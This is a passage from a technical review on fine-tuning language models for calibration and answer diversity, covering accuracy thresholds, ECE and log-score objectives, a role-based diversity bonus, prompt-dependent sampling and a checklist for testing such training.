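Xiao and colleagues explain the difference between CFT and RCFT with an accuracy threshold, which is the highest accuracy any version of a model can reach with an ECE of zero. If the threshold is 60%, a version with 55% accuracy could become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, but a version with 80% accuracy would have to drop to 60% or lower. They place most aligned models below the threshold and the RCFT models above it, where they expect a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. Their theory does not give a value for the threshold or for the calibration error that comes with exceeding it.

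A model that always reports its average accuracy has an ECE of zero, however accurate it is, so the trade-off does not follow from the definition of calibration. A threshold below the model's best accuracy must therefore come from limits on what the model can represent or what fine-tuning can reach. Overfitting may be part of the explanation, since RCFT's 15- to 19-point lead over CFT vanished on the new data set.

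ECE should not be the only training goal. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model on the calibration term alone, it ended up guessing at random, with 25% accuracy and an ECE near zero. The log score would have penalized those guesses.

This fix applies to questions with a right answer. To correct the proportions a model assigns to different opinions, a developer can instead fine-tune it on known distributions, as in Spectrum Tuning.

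### Making the behaviour depend on the prompt

The conflicts above arise when both objectives apply to the same prompt. A request for the best answer and a request for a random draw are different prompts, so a flexible enough model can have a narrow distribution for the first and a broad one for the second. Arabi and colleagues trained with the witness advantage only on requests for a draw, and the model largely kept its other abilities.

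*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a switch of this kind for open-ended requests. During training, the system prompt assigns the model one of six numbered roles. Each reply receives a quality reward. If its quality passes a threshold based on five samples from the original model, it also receives a bonus for its embedding distance from the closest of the other five replies. The threshold prevents strange or irrelevant text from receiving the bonus. To get varied replies, the user asks under several roles. Without a role, the model gives its standard single answer.

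The method raised the number of different answers to "Name a shade of blue" from 18 to 40 in 100 replies from Qwen3-8B. Across the open-ended tests, embedding distance was 0.48, compared with 0.27 for the best model trained with Diverse Preference Optimization. The average first-attempt score on seven general tests was 10.3 points higher than the original model's. The embedding result is weaker evidence of diversity than the count of shades, because it partly measures what the reward trained for.

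The bonus rewards replies for differing from one another, but it doesn't specify what share of replies each answer should get. When only two answers are possible, at least five of the six replies must share their answer with another, so the method helps little on a question whose answers should split 80/20. To train that split, the developer needs prompts that call for a random draw and a reward or loss computed from the target shares.

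Prompts alone can produce some of this behaviour. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) counts functionally different replies, on the principle that the right amount of variety depends on the task. Replacing a general system prompt with one suited to the task raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's count from 2.7 to 4.2 in one category of tasks. In another category, the count stayed close to one.

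The approach depends on the model's ability to follow the request in each prompt. In experiments by Dierking and colleagues, one-sided training weakened this ability. The training data should therefore include pairs of prompts that differ only in what they request, such as "Which answer is more popular?" and "Answer as a random member of this population".

### Choosing a design and testing it

No study cited here compares the three designs on the same model and data. The choice therefore depends mainly on what the developer can change and what users will ask.

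1. Write down the correct distribution for each kind of request. If it is a single answer, leave the sampling probabilities to preference training and apply a scoring rule only to the stated confidence.
2. If users can say whether they want the best answer or a draw, make the behaviour depend on the prompt. This avoids most conflicts.
3. If a neutral prompt must produce a spread of answers, use a joint loss. Compare responses within each answer, as GDPO does, so that the preference reward does not affect the shares.
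4. If the reward must also compare different answers, measure the gap. With an 80/20 target, a reward gap of 1.39 and no KL penalty, the log score needs a weight of about 10 to keep A below 82%.
5. If only the finished model is available, try temperature scaling, then fine-tune with a small learning rate.
6. Remove stated confidence from a response before the preference reward model scores it, and let only the scoring rule judge the number.

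Tests at every checkpoint have to cover both the model's distributions and its quality as an assistant. The distribution tests measure the TV distance on unseen prompts, the share of unusable replies and, for questions with a right answer, both the Brier score and ECE. The assistant tests measure accuracy and instruction following, and compare ordinary replies with those of the model before the change. A prompt-dependent model also needs a leakage test to check that its answers to factual questions do not become more random and that its draws do not collapse when the conversation contains other instructions.

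Lovén and colleagues show that the number of outcomes needed to detect exaggerated confidence grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration, so detecting a bias half as large takes four times as many outcomes.

To test whether an ability survived, Yuan fixed a tolerance of five points in advance and required the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within it. A result of "no significant difference" is not enough, because a test can be too small to detect a loss. Exact matching can also understate accuracy. At one checkpoint, it put a run's accuracy on the extraction task at 55%, but almost all the errors were differences in form, such as "1" instead of "Item 1". When Yuan accepted both forms, accuracy was 98%.

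Finally, the developer should train a control model without the added term, on the same data and for the same number of steps. The developer should also repeat all the tests after any later training stage, because another round of preference training on the same prompts can narrow the distributions again.
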